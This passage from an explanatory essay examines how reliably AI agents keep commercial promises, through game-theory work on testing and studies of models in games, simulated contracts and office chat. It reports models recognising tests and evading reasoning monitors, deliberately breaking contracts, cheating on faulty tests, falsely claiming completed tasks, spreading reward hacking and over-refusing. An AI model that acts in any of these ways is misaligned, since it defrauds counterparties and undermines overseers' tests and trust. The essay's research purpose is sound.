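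The method saves the most runs when the tester can read the probabilities directly from the model. A supplier that sees only decisions would have to repeat each context perhaps 100 times, as the researchers did in a smaller experiment. Testing 900 contexts this way would take 90,000 runs, as many as trying 90,000 contexts once each. The researchers suggest saving runs by dropping contexts early if they are unlikely to be among the worst.

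### When the agent cannot tell a test from reality

We have assumed so far that an agent's breach rate is fixed, but an agent might pay in a test because it is a test, and then keep the money when the order is real. A stateless model's lack of memory makes commitments difficult in other ways, but it helps the tester here. Unlike a person, the model can't remember having taken a test, so if the test looks exactly like the real task, it must behave the same way in both.

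*Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an agent looks after a user's money. Investing the money is worth 1 to the agent and stealing it is worth 3. The user first runs the agent in a simulation, and if it steals there, it never gets the real money and ends up with 0.

Suppose there are k tests and the agent steals with probability p in every run. It passes all the tests with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The real run is then worth (1 − p) × 1 + p × 3, or 1 + 2p, so the agent expects

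(1 − p)ᵏ(1 + 2p).

Without a test, the agent's expected payoff is largest at p = 1, so it always steals. With one test, the expected payoff is 1 + p − 2p². Its slope, 1 − 4p, is zero at p = 1/4, where the payoff peaks at 9/8. The agent then fails the test a quarter of the time and, if it passes, steals a quarter of the time. With two tests, the slope is −6p(1 − p), which is never positive, so the agent does best with p = 0 and never steals.

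In general, let u be the value of honest behaviour to the agent and v the value of stealing. Per unit of p, a small increase adds v − u to the value of the real run and subtracts u for each test. Stealing stops being worthwhile once the number of tests reaches (v − u)/u. If an honest order is worth 10 to the workshop and unpaid parts are worth 110, ten practice orders remove the incentive to steal for an agent that pursues the workshop's profit. If a breach were worth a million times as much as honest dealing, removing the incentive would take about a million tests.

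This reasoning applies to an agent whose policy best serves its aims. Current training may not produce such agents, but *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) notes that for the reasoning to apply, an agent only has to behave as if it reasoned strategically. The paper considers a company that runs a coding assistant through 1,000 tests and, if it never plants a security hole, uses it 10,000 times. Before the tests, the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning it wants to plant such holes. In the paper's main example, honest work is worth nothing to a misaligned assistant.

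| Type of misaligned assistant | Chance of passing 1,000 tests | Chance that an assistant that passed is misaligned | Security holes in 10,000 uses if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always has a 1% breach rate | 0.004% | 0.004% | 100 |
| Chooses its breach rate but can't recognise tests | 37% | 27% | 10 |
| Recognises every test | 100% | 50% | 10,000 |

The same clean record is almost conclusive in the first case and worthless in the third. In the second, the assistant chooses a breach rate of about one in 1,000, which is low enough to give it about a 37% chance of passing. Adding tests would make it breach less often, but its chance of passing would stay the same. The calculation also assumes that the company notices every security hole, which is much harder than noticing an unpaid invoice.

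### Screening and disciplining

*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) distinguishes two benefits of tests that AI agents can't tell apart from real work. The first is screening, which detects misaligned agents before they are given real work. The second is disciplining, which gets misaligned agents to behave well in real work too, because they can't risk failing what might be a test.

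How often an agent chooses to keep a promise depends on what it wants. In the paper's model, a misaligned agent that is put to real use gains R if it breaks the promise and loses 1 if it keeps it. It gets 0 if nobody uses it. It will therefore never choose a keep rate above R/(R + 1), because at any higher rate it would rather not be used. Each test then has at least a 1/(R + 1) chance of exposing it, and with enough tests the user will almost certainly catch it. Suppose R is 9, the user rejects the agent after one failure, and the agent chooses the keep rate that maximizes its expected payoff. It then passes 10 tests about 13% of the time and 30 tests less than 2% of the time.

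The supplier's reliance threshold is 90%. If R is 9 or less, screening is the better aim, because a misaligned agent never keeps its promises often enough. If R is 19, a misaligned agent is willing to keep up to 95% of its promises, so the supplier could run a very large number of tests and accept any agent that pays in, say, 94% of them, rather than demand a perfect record. A misaligned agent would then keep its promises just often enough to pass, and the supplier would profit from it as well as from the aligned ones.

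The supplier must be able to commit to this rule in advance. Otherwise, if dealing with a known misaligned agent were profitable, the supplier would deal with it whatever the tests showed, and the agent would have no reason to behave well. Chen and colleagues prove that without such a commitment, the supplier can do no better than if it dealt only with aligned agents.

Screening, by contrast, works without the tester committing to a plan in advance, but only if the agent has no memory. Testers can choose the number of tests at random so that an agent with memory doesn't know how many to expect. But a misaligned agent can still behave well until the last possible round, as it can in a deal carried out in stages. Chen and colleagues show that testing an agent with memory is useless unless the tester has committed to a plan that sometimes deploys the agent without enough evidence.

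### Paying for tests

A counterparty that can test a commitment may still choose not to, because testing costs money. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) describe a saver with $100,000 who considers hiring a company's AI to manage it. If the AI is honest, it earns a $50,000 profit, which the saver and the company share equally. The company could instead instruct the AI to take all $150,000. For $7,000, the saver can run the AI in a simulation and learn what it will do.

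If the saver always tested, the company would always be honest, and the saver would then be wasting $7,000. If the saver never tested, the company would steal. In the equilibrium with testing, each side makes the other indifferent:

- The company steals with probability x. Trusting it blindly costs the saver an extra $100,000 × x, and testing costs $7,000, so x is 7%.
- The saver trusts blindly with probability y. Stealing is worth $150,000 × y to the company and honesty is worth $25,000, so y is 1/6. The saver tests the other 5/6 of the time.

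The AI keeps its commitment 93% of the time, well above the saver's 80% threshold for relying on it, and both sides are better off than without a deal. The breach rate equals the cost of a test divided by the loss from a breach. If a test cost $1,000, the company would steal only 1% of the time, but the saver would test as often as before. In another equilibrium, the saver expects theft and walks away without testing.

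This simulation reveals the exact action that the AI will take. Testing a model that samples its words at random usually reveals only a keep rate, and that can make the test useless. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar deal in which an investor lends $100,000, each side gains $20,000 if the borrower's robot is honest, and a test costs $2,000. The investor's threshold is a keep rate of 100/120, or about 83%. A borrower who expects a test has no reason to supply a robot with a higher keep rate, because the investor will accept one at 83%. But at that rate the investor only breaks even on average before paying for the test, and so can't recover its cost. The investor therefore doesn't test, the borrower has no reason to be honest, and the deal falls through.

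This is awkward for the average-case view, because the investor can measure the average perfectly and still gain nothing from it. The problem eases if the investor has a safer deal available. Suppose this deal brings each side $10,000 if the robot is honest and loses the investor only $25,000 if it isn't. To get the larger deal, the borrower now has to offer a keep rate of about 88%, which leaves the investor nearly $5,900 on average before paying for the test. A supplier could give itself a similar alternative by being ready to ship a smaller order.

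The result also assumes that the borrower can set the keep rate precisely. A workshop that rents a ready-made model has only crude control over that rate. If the developer sets the rate for thousands of customers with different thresholds, the developer can't lower it to each customer's threshold.

### Models that recognise tests

The benefits of testing a forgetful agent depend on the tests looking real. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which software in diesel cars detected emissions tests and hid how much the cars polluted. The software didn't need to remember earlier tests, because it could detect the one in progress.

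Language models often do the same. In September 2025, Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reported that Anthropic's new model had shown awareness of being tested about 13% of the time, much more than earlier models. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found remarks showing such awareness in 16% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 43% from a version of GPT-5.5. These figures count only what the models wrote, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so GPT-5.6 Sol's lower figure doesn't show that it recognises fewer tests.

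Anthropic tested how much this recognition affects behaviour by suppressing internal features of Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent fake or suspicious material. The model then mentioned tests much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognising tests explained only part of its improvement. A supplier couldn't repeat this experiment on a closed model, because it requires access to the model's internals.

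The newest evidence suggests that the problem is growing. According to OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the model showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. It scored about the same as its predecessor on most alignment tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz takes the similar scores as a sign of decline, because he expects test results to become more misleading over time. His worry is reasonable, but the scores would also be similar if the model recognised more tests and behaved the same in them.

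A model with a perfect test score may still fail sometimes. OpenAI tested whether models facing a very hard or impossible task would go beyond the target they were allowed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. This is a large improvement, but by the rule of three, no failures in 100 trials would still allow a failure rate as high as 3%, even if the model had treated every trial as real. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

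Testing can still be useful when an agent recognises some of the tests. Suppose an agent always pays when it recognises a test and otherwise behaves as it would with a real order. If it recognises 43% of the tests, only the other 57% count, and the bound on its breach rate rises from 3/n to about 5.3/n. The tester can offset this by running less than twice as many tests. If the agent recognises 99%, the bound is 300/n, and the tester needs 100 times as many.

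No number of tests will catch an agent that breaks its promise only when it recognises that it is in real use. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues consider an agent that sometimes sees a clue that could appear only in real use, so it can behave perfectly until it sees one and then break its promise. But Chen and colleagues prove that a tester can screen out misaligned agents almost perfectly if everything the agent might see in real use also has some minimum chance of appearing in each test.

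A workshop can test a model on orders for machine parts by feeding old invoices through its usual software and disconnecting the payment at the end. The model will see much the same documents as in a real order. A chance to seize control of a company's computers is much harder to fake convincingly. Testing is therefore most informative for small, routine promises, which also need the fewest tests.

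### Telling keepers from breakers

If a counterparty can't distinguish agents that keep their promises from agents that break them, there may be little reason to be, or to build, an agent that keeps them. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier worked out how accurately people need to tell the two apart. In his model, people can judge each other's character, but not perfectly. Promise-keepers cooperate with anyone they believe is another promise-keeper, and promise-breakers cheat whenever they would benefit.

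Let G be what each side gains from an honest deal, compared with no deal, B what a breaker gains by cheating a keeper, and L what the keeper then loses. Gauthier uses three probabilities (all three letters had other meanings earlier):

- p is the chance that two keepers who meet recognise each other and cooperate.
- q is the chance that a keeper who meets a breaker fails to recognise it and gets cheated.
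- r is the share of keepers in the population.

A keeper gains rpG on average from other keepers and loses (1 − r)qL to breakers. A breaker gains rqB. Being a keeper is therefore better if rpG − (1 − r)qL is greater than rqB, and dividing by rqG gives

p/q > B/G + (1 − r)L/(rG).

Gauthier writes this with payoffs on a scale from 0 for being cheated to 1 for cheating. If making no deal is worth u′ on that scale and cooperation is worth u″, then B = 1 − u′, G = u″ − u′ and L = u′.

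Suppose firms use AI agents to trade with one another, and a firm gains 10 from an honest deal, gains 100 by cheating an honest partner and loses 90 if a partner cheats it. If half the agents are keepers, they earn more than breakers only if they recognise one another more than 19 times as often as breakers fool them. Even if keepers recognise one another 95% of the time, breakers must therefore fool them less than 5% of the time. The required ratio falls to 11 if 90% of agents are keepers and rises to 91 if only 10% are, so keepers have the most trouble getting established where they are rare.

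The 1,000 tests in the coding example fall far short of this condition. Keepers always pass, and breakers that can't recognise the tests pass 37% of the time, so the ratio of their pass rates is only 2.7. Backstops make the condition easier to meet. If penalties reduce the gain from cheating to 15, damages reduce the victim's loss to 10, and half the agents are keepers, the ratio only has to exceed 2.5, so the tests are sufficient.

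If breakers recognise every test, they pass as often as keepers do and the ratio is 1. A ratio of 1 is never enough as long as cheating brings a greater gain than honest dealing. Gauthier was writing about people who choose their own character, but a developer chooses a model's policy by training it. With such tests, a developer that spends money on making its model keep promises could not show customers the difference, because a model that breaks promises would have the same results.

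## How often current models keep their commitments

The supplier of machine parts needs a purchasing agent that pays more than 90% of the time. Since April 2026, researchers have published several studies of how often language models do what they said they would. These studies give a first idea of whether models meet even the average-case standard, though none followed real promises between firms or tested the strongest models on sale at the end of 2026.

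They also give some evidence on whether breaches look random. If they do, a supplier can treat them as a running cost. If a model always breaks its commitments in particular situations, the supplier may be able to avoid those situations, but a searcher can also look for them.

### Announcements in games

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six classic games for groups of three to five players. In one game, each player has 5 tokens and can put some into a common pool, which grows by half before the players split it equally. With three players, a token in the pool returns only half a token to the player who gave it, so each player does best by giving nothing, although all three do better if everyone gives everything than if no one gives anything. The model read the rules, an announcement made in its name (for example, that it would contribute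 4 tokens) and the other players' announcements, then privately chose what to do.

On average, the models departed from the announced action in 56.6% of scenarios, with rates from 29% for a small Qwen model to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash. A keep rate of 43% would be far too low for the supplier. But the figure is weak evidence about how models treat promises, because the experimenters chose the announcements and told the models to maximise their payout. A model that maximised its payout and ignored its announcement would match the announcement only by chance, one time in six in the three games with six actions and one time in two in the three games with two actions. It would therefore break (5/6 + 1/2)/2, or 66.7%, of its announcements. GPT-5-mini broke exactly 66.7%, and most of the other models were not far below.

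Shi and colleagues argue that models that break assigned announcements would probably break their own too. That is plausible, but a model that chooses its own announcements might announce only what it intends to do. Many of the breaches were also harmless to the group. Models deviated 72.9% of the time when they could gain without hurting the group, and 38.4% of the time when their gain came at the group's expense. The 38.4% figure is the better comparison for an unpaid invoice.

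The researchers sampled each decision five times and counted only the most common answer, which hides random variation. In a game with two actions, a model with a 30% chance of breaking its word on each try would break it in only 16% of majority votes, and one with a 70% chance would break it in 84%. Models differ greatly in how random they are. All five samples agreed in 92.7% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but in only 22.2% for the small Qwen model. In most scenarios, Claude would therefore either keep its word every time or break it every time, so sending the same request again would rarely change the result.

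In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let models write their own announcements. Five agents played together for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, acted, and then saw what the others had done. The table gives each model's lowest and highest rate of broken announcements when it played with copies of itself.

| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
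|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (a joint project that pays by the lowest effort) | 61.9% (one player must volunteer to bear a cost) |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (the joint project) | 96.7% (diners split a restaurant bill) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% (fishing in a shared lake) | 98.6% (a bar that is fun only if it is half empty) |

The rates vary so widely that a single average for a model would be almost meaningless. A supplier would need the rate for deals like its own.

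In the games with the most breaches, agents had already described more than 90% of them in their private plans, so these breaches were not slips. The main exception was GPT-5.2 in the volunteering game, where only 4.5% of breaches matched such a plan. However, the prompts asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ. The software also showed each agent its plan again when it had to act, so it is not very surprising that the agent followed it.

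Repeating the games changed how often models broke their announcements, though not always for the better. In the restaurant game, Claude broke every announcement in the first round, 6% in the second and 12–28% after that. In the volunteering game, GPT-5.2's rate rose from 10% to more than 30%. Models can also break fewer announcements without making more useful ones. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played the restaurant game together, both began by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one about 90% of the time. By the fourth round they announced the expensive dish and ordered it. They earned no more than before, because they had stopped promising anything useful. Similarly, a purchasing agent could have a perfect record by never promising to pay on delivery.

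Relying on announcements could reduce an agent's earnings. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned 0.02 per round in the restaurant game while the Claude agents earned 2.62, apparently because Llama ordered the cheap dish when the others announced that they would. But groups of Llama agents broke 98.4% of their announcements by saying they would order the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one, which left everyone better off. Shi and colleagues warn against using their rates as estimates for deployed systems.

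Messages that nobody enforces can still make behaviour steadier. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) ran 19,200 ten-round games between pairs of small open models. In half of the games, each player sent a one-sentence message before every round. Players switched between their two actions from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Messages made play significantly steadier in 71 of 96 combinations of model, game and story, and less steady in five. With messages, players also chose the mutually beneficial action more often and earned more.

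The researchers measured whether players repeated their actions, not whether they did what their messages had said. A player that promised to cooperate and cheated ten times in a row would count as perfectly stable. The results are better evidence on whether players acted randomly. A player that chooses between two actions independently each round, with a fixed probability p of choosing the first, switches with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. Without messages, two of the four models switched more than 90% of the time, and most of their players alternated in every round. Their actions split almost evenly, which could look random, but each action could usually be predicted from the one before.

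### A contract with a final payment

Of these experiments, ContractSim is the closest to the purchasing agent's situation. In Sajja and Zimmermann's simulated catering business, a contract runs for eleven weeks and alternates six payments with five deliveries. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol each played both customer and supplier against simple programs, for a total of 4,860 games. The researchers wrote the 180 contracts themselves, so bad bargaining could not affect the results.

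One of the programs complied with the contract as long as the other side did, yet the models playing against it broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of games. As suppliers, Gemini did so in 16% of games, GPT-5.6 Sol in 29% and Claude in 42%. A supplier program designed to comply did so in 3%, because of bad luck with its ingredients. As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract first in 90% of games, typically by withholding the last payment after receiving all the goods.

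Before any breach by the other side, GPT-5.6 Sol complied in 83% of its turns as a customer, roughly the rate of a customer that pays five instalments out of six. Suppose the machine-parts supplier sells to such a customer, with six payments of 100 and total costs of 540. It gains 60 if the customer pays in full and loses 40 if the last payment never comes. If the customer withholds that payment in 90% of contracts, the supplier loses an average of 30 per contract. But the supplier can foresee this breach and avoid most of the loss by asking for the final payment before the final delivery. If the same number of payments were missed at random, no change in the schedule would help as much.

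Difficult terms don't explain the breach rate, which hardly fell as the chance that a complying supplier could meet the terms rose from 55% to 95%. In a preliminary analysis of the models' written reasoning, 93.6% of customers' breaches and 55.6% of suppliers' breaches looked deliberate.

The standard prompt told the agents only to maximise their utility, and breaking the contract increased it. As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol earned about 6% more than the complying program. When the researchers added an instruction not to break the contract first, or told the agents that the parties would deal with each other again, the breach rate fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%. Customers then lost most of their extra profit, and suppliers earned much less than the complying program.

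With the standard prompt, none of the models reached a keep rate of 90%. With the additional text, keep rates were between 87% and 97%, so only some of the models would satisfy the machine-parts supplier. This supports the claim that average-case reliability is achievable, but it also shows that the average depends on the instructions as well as the model. The workshop writes those instructions, the supplier can't see them, and the workshop earns more if it leaves out the sentence about keeping promises. A supplier that relies on such figures should therefore ask for the instructions as well as the model's name, or make sure that a breach costs the workshop more than it gains.

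### Promising too much and refusing too much

Models can fail to keep a promise without having any reason to break it. Tang and colleagues gave models 293 requests for later action, such as a reminder the next morning, and varied the tools available. With no tools and no information about what would happen after the conversation, four small open-weight models failed in 45.9% of replies. They promised something they had no means of doing in 37.2% of replies and claimed to have already done it in 8.7%. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4%, mostly because it told users that it couldn't help later or explained how to arrange a reminder themselves.

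The average failure rate depended heavily on where the requests came from. The small models failed on 12% of requests from customer-support data, 26% of those from voice-assistant commands and 52% of those written from templates, many of which asked the model to remember something for next time. The automated checker also counted some honest replies as failures. Accepting every correction the human annotators made in the models' favour lowers the overall failure rate from 45.9% to 31.5%, which is still very high. GPT-6.1 Sol's figure is less certain because the same model was also the judge.

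A developer can reduce these failures, but a model that makes fewer empty promises may also refuse requests that it could have carried out. Tang and colleagues call this over-refusal and measured it for three fixes. Over-refusal can't occur when the model has no tools, because it can't carry out any of the requests.

| Fix for the small models | Change in failures, no tools | Change in failures, with a scheduling tool | Change in over-refusal, with a scheduling tool |
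|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model when it runs and what it remembers | −20.9 points | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Instruct it to use the tool or say no | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check each reply and rewrite the bad ones | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

With a scheduling tool, the over-refusal rate is a share of only the 193 requests the model could have carried out, while the failure rate is a share of all 293. The instruction therefore caused about 17 wrong refusals for every 13 failures it prevented. It is worthwhile only if an empty promise does the user more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a kept one does good. Someone who needs a reminder to take medicine might accept that trade-off, but someone who wants a reminder to water the plants probably wouldn't. The machine-parts supplier would accept it easily, because it loses nine times as much from a broken promise as it gains from a kept one.

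Checking and rewriting replies worked better here, but it increased over-refusal by 5 points when the tool was a memory store. It also makes the reply honest without completing the task, so the user learns that nobody has set the reminder but still doesn't have one. None of the fixes reliably made a model use a tool it had.

This trade-off is a problem for the strict view because a model can most easily raise its keep rate in every context by promising less, and can avoid breaking any promises by making none. A worst-case score therefore means little unless it is reported with the share of useful requests that the model accepts. The problem is milder for the average-case view, since evaluators can weigh the useful promises a model didn't make against the ones it broke.

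### Ordinary pressure at work

Wei and colleagues tested six models on 1,080 episodes of simulated office chat in which nobody tried to trick the assistant. The assistant promised a colleague to do something, such as book a room, once a condition was met. Other people then chatted, asked it questions and sometimes told it not to bother. The table shows the results when the assistant had no instructions about who could cancel the promise.

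| Model | Dropped the promise though nobody had cancelled | Dropped it without checking after someone with no right to cancel spoke up | Carried it out after the person it was owed to had cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8% | 18% | 69% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 8% | 19% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 61% | 39% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31% | 64% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36% | 58% | 8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 28% | 0% |

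Even with nobody interfering, only the two models in the first rows had keep rates near or above 90%, and they were also the models that often went ahead after a cancellation. They typically acknowledged the cancellation, then booked the room anyway a few messages later. The purchasing agent would make the same kind of mistake if it paid a supplier that had waived the bill.

GPT-6.1 Sol's 17% failure rate looks systematic rather than random. It probably comes entirely from one of the six kinds of promise, since one in six is about 17%. The model had promised to post an announcement, but the request left out the text, so it asked for the text instead of posting, which was arguably the right thing to do.

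The model's other mistakes also had a pattern. It checked with the person concerned after 92% of hints from a colleague and 97% of automated notices, but it usually obeyed a direct "don't do it" from the same colleague. It dropped the promise every time the instruction came from the person's manager, so someone trying to make it break its word would need only one plain sentence.

These results give the strict view some support, because the bad contexts were neither rare nor hard to find. But offices produce such messages every day, so an average over realistic contexts would count them. A developer could also have found the problem by ordinary testing, and for GPT-6.1 Sol a paragraph of instructions almost removed it. But with the same paragraph, GPT-6 Luna went ahead with promises after a valid cancellation in 49% of runs, up from 21%.

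Written records helped only when combined with instructions on who may cancel a promise. The researchers gave five of the models a ledger for noting each promise and any change to it. Gemma then carried out cancelled promises in 4% of runs instead of 53%, including promises cancelled by a named stand-in. But without the instructions, the models recorded invalid cancellations as valid in 42% to 85% of runs, and then acted on those records. With both the ledger and the instructions, GPT-6 Luna handled 83% of episodes entirely correctly, up from 49% with the instructions alone. A workshop that keeps notes for its purchasing agent should therefore record who changed an order and whether that person had the authority.

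### Breaches that spread

A supplier with many promises can rely on the average only if breaches are largely independent, and agents that read one another's work may not break rules independently. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents received programming problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Their instructions were not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any impossible task. Some cheated by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test required. They broke a rule rather than a promise, but in both cases an agent violates an obligation because it gains by doing so.

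When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions. If the record showed a cheat that the system had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% if it showed only honest work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw those cheats still cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents were honest, and the other 191 were free to choose. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of free agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. That comparison alone can't prove who influenced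 whom, but the experiments with planted records show that seeing a cheat causes cheating.

In separate teams of 256 where agents saw no earlier work, only 2 of 159 cheated. At that rate, we would expect two or three cheats among 191 agents, whereas a 30% rate means about 57. A bank or large supplier that tested agents one at a time would have badly underestimated its losses.

Cheating in the networks reached 12% instead of 30% when honest agents posted warnings, and all 3,055 agents followed the rule when the networks moved on to a second problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The networks used a single model and only programming problems, and the researcher planted the first cheat.

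Agents were also less influenced by an accepted cheat when they didn't remember the earlier conversation. Agents that continued in the same conversation after seeing an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in 70% of cases, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh run took over with only the first run's notes, the rates were 39% after an accepted cheat and 32% after an empty record. The bad example seems to influence agents mainly through the text they can see, so a deployer can contain its effect by controlling what enters the shared record. The deployer should probably keep out rejected cheats as well as accepted ones, although Vaid did not test this.

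Copies can also fail together without influencing one another. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), three copies of a model each judged a teammate in the card game Hanabi. All three were wrong together 3.5 to 18.6 times as often as they would have been with independent errors, and a shared transcript explained only part of this. If each copy were wrong 20% of the time, all three would be wrong in 0.8% of cases if their errors were independent, and in about 3% to 15% at the rates above.

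Buying models from several companies only partly prevents them from failing together. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that failures were least correlated when two companies' models worked separately, but even then the odds that one failed were about 18 times higher when the other had failed. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also reports that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. It recommends measuring how similarly models behave instead of counting providers.

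### The experiment nobody has run

These results only partly support the average-case view. Newer models and a few sentences of instruction can bring breaches down to a few percent, which is good enough for many small promises. But the breach rate varies so much with the game, the instructions and the other agents' behaviour that a figure from one setting can't safely be used in another. Defenders of the strict view can also point out that models which mostly behaved well alone went wrong after a single message or bad example.

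There is less evidence for the other two views. ContractSim's agents behaved better when told about repeated dealing, but this shows only how models respond to a description of incentives. The case for reputation and law depends on whether real penalties make deployers choose better instructions, which nobody tested. None of the experiments included anyone trying one wording after another to make a model break a commercial promise, so they can't show how hard it would be to find such a breach.

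*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) has the closest design so far. It tested 16 models on the same tasks in a plain environment and in versions with added hazards, such as planted instructions and technical faults. False claims of success rose from 27.4% of runs in the plain version to 61.4% with all the hazards combined. Of the failures in the combined version, 18.9% appeared in none of the matching single-hazard runs, so testing hazards one at a time would have missed them. But the tasks were not promises, and the study did not search for each model's weakest point when choosing hazards.

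Research still lacks a test of the same commitments in both ordinary contexts and contexts found by searching for failures. Researchers could place promises to pay, to respect a price limit and to keep a secret in 300 contexts drawn from real business records. Running each context ten times would give the average rate at which the model keeps its promises, and would show how much of the failure is random and how much comes from particular contexts. People and automated search programs would then get 3,000 tries at writing the part of the context that a counterparty controls, and the researchers would record how the lowest keep rate found so far falls as the number of tries grows. They would repeat both parts with neutral instructions, with instructions to maximise profit and with instructions to keep promises.

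At 5 cents a run, each part would cost $150, or $300 for each model and set of instructions, not counting the work of preparing the contexts and writing the attacks. If the best wording found in 3,000 tries still left the keep rate above 90%, the machine-parts supplier could rely on the agent even when someone had made a moderate effort to subvert it. If ten tries were enough to push the rate below that, even a high average in ordinary business would be of little use to anyone with a hostile counterparty.
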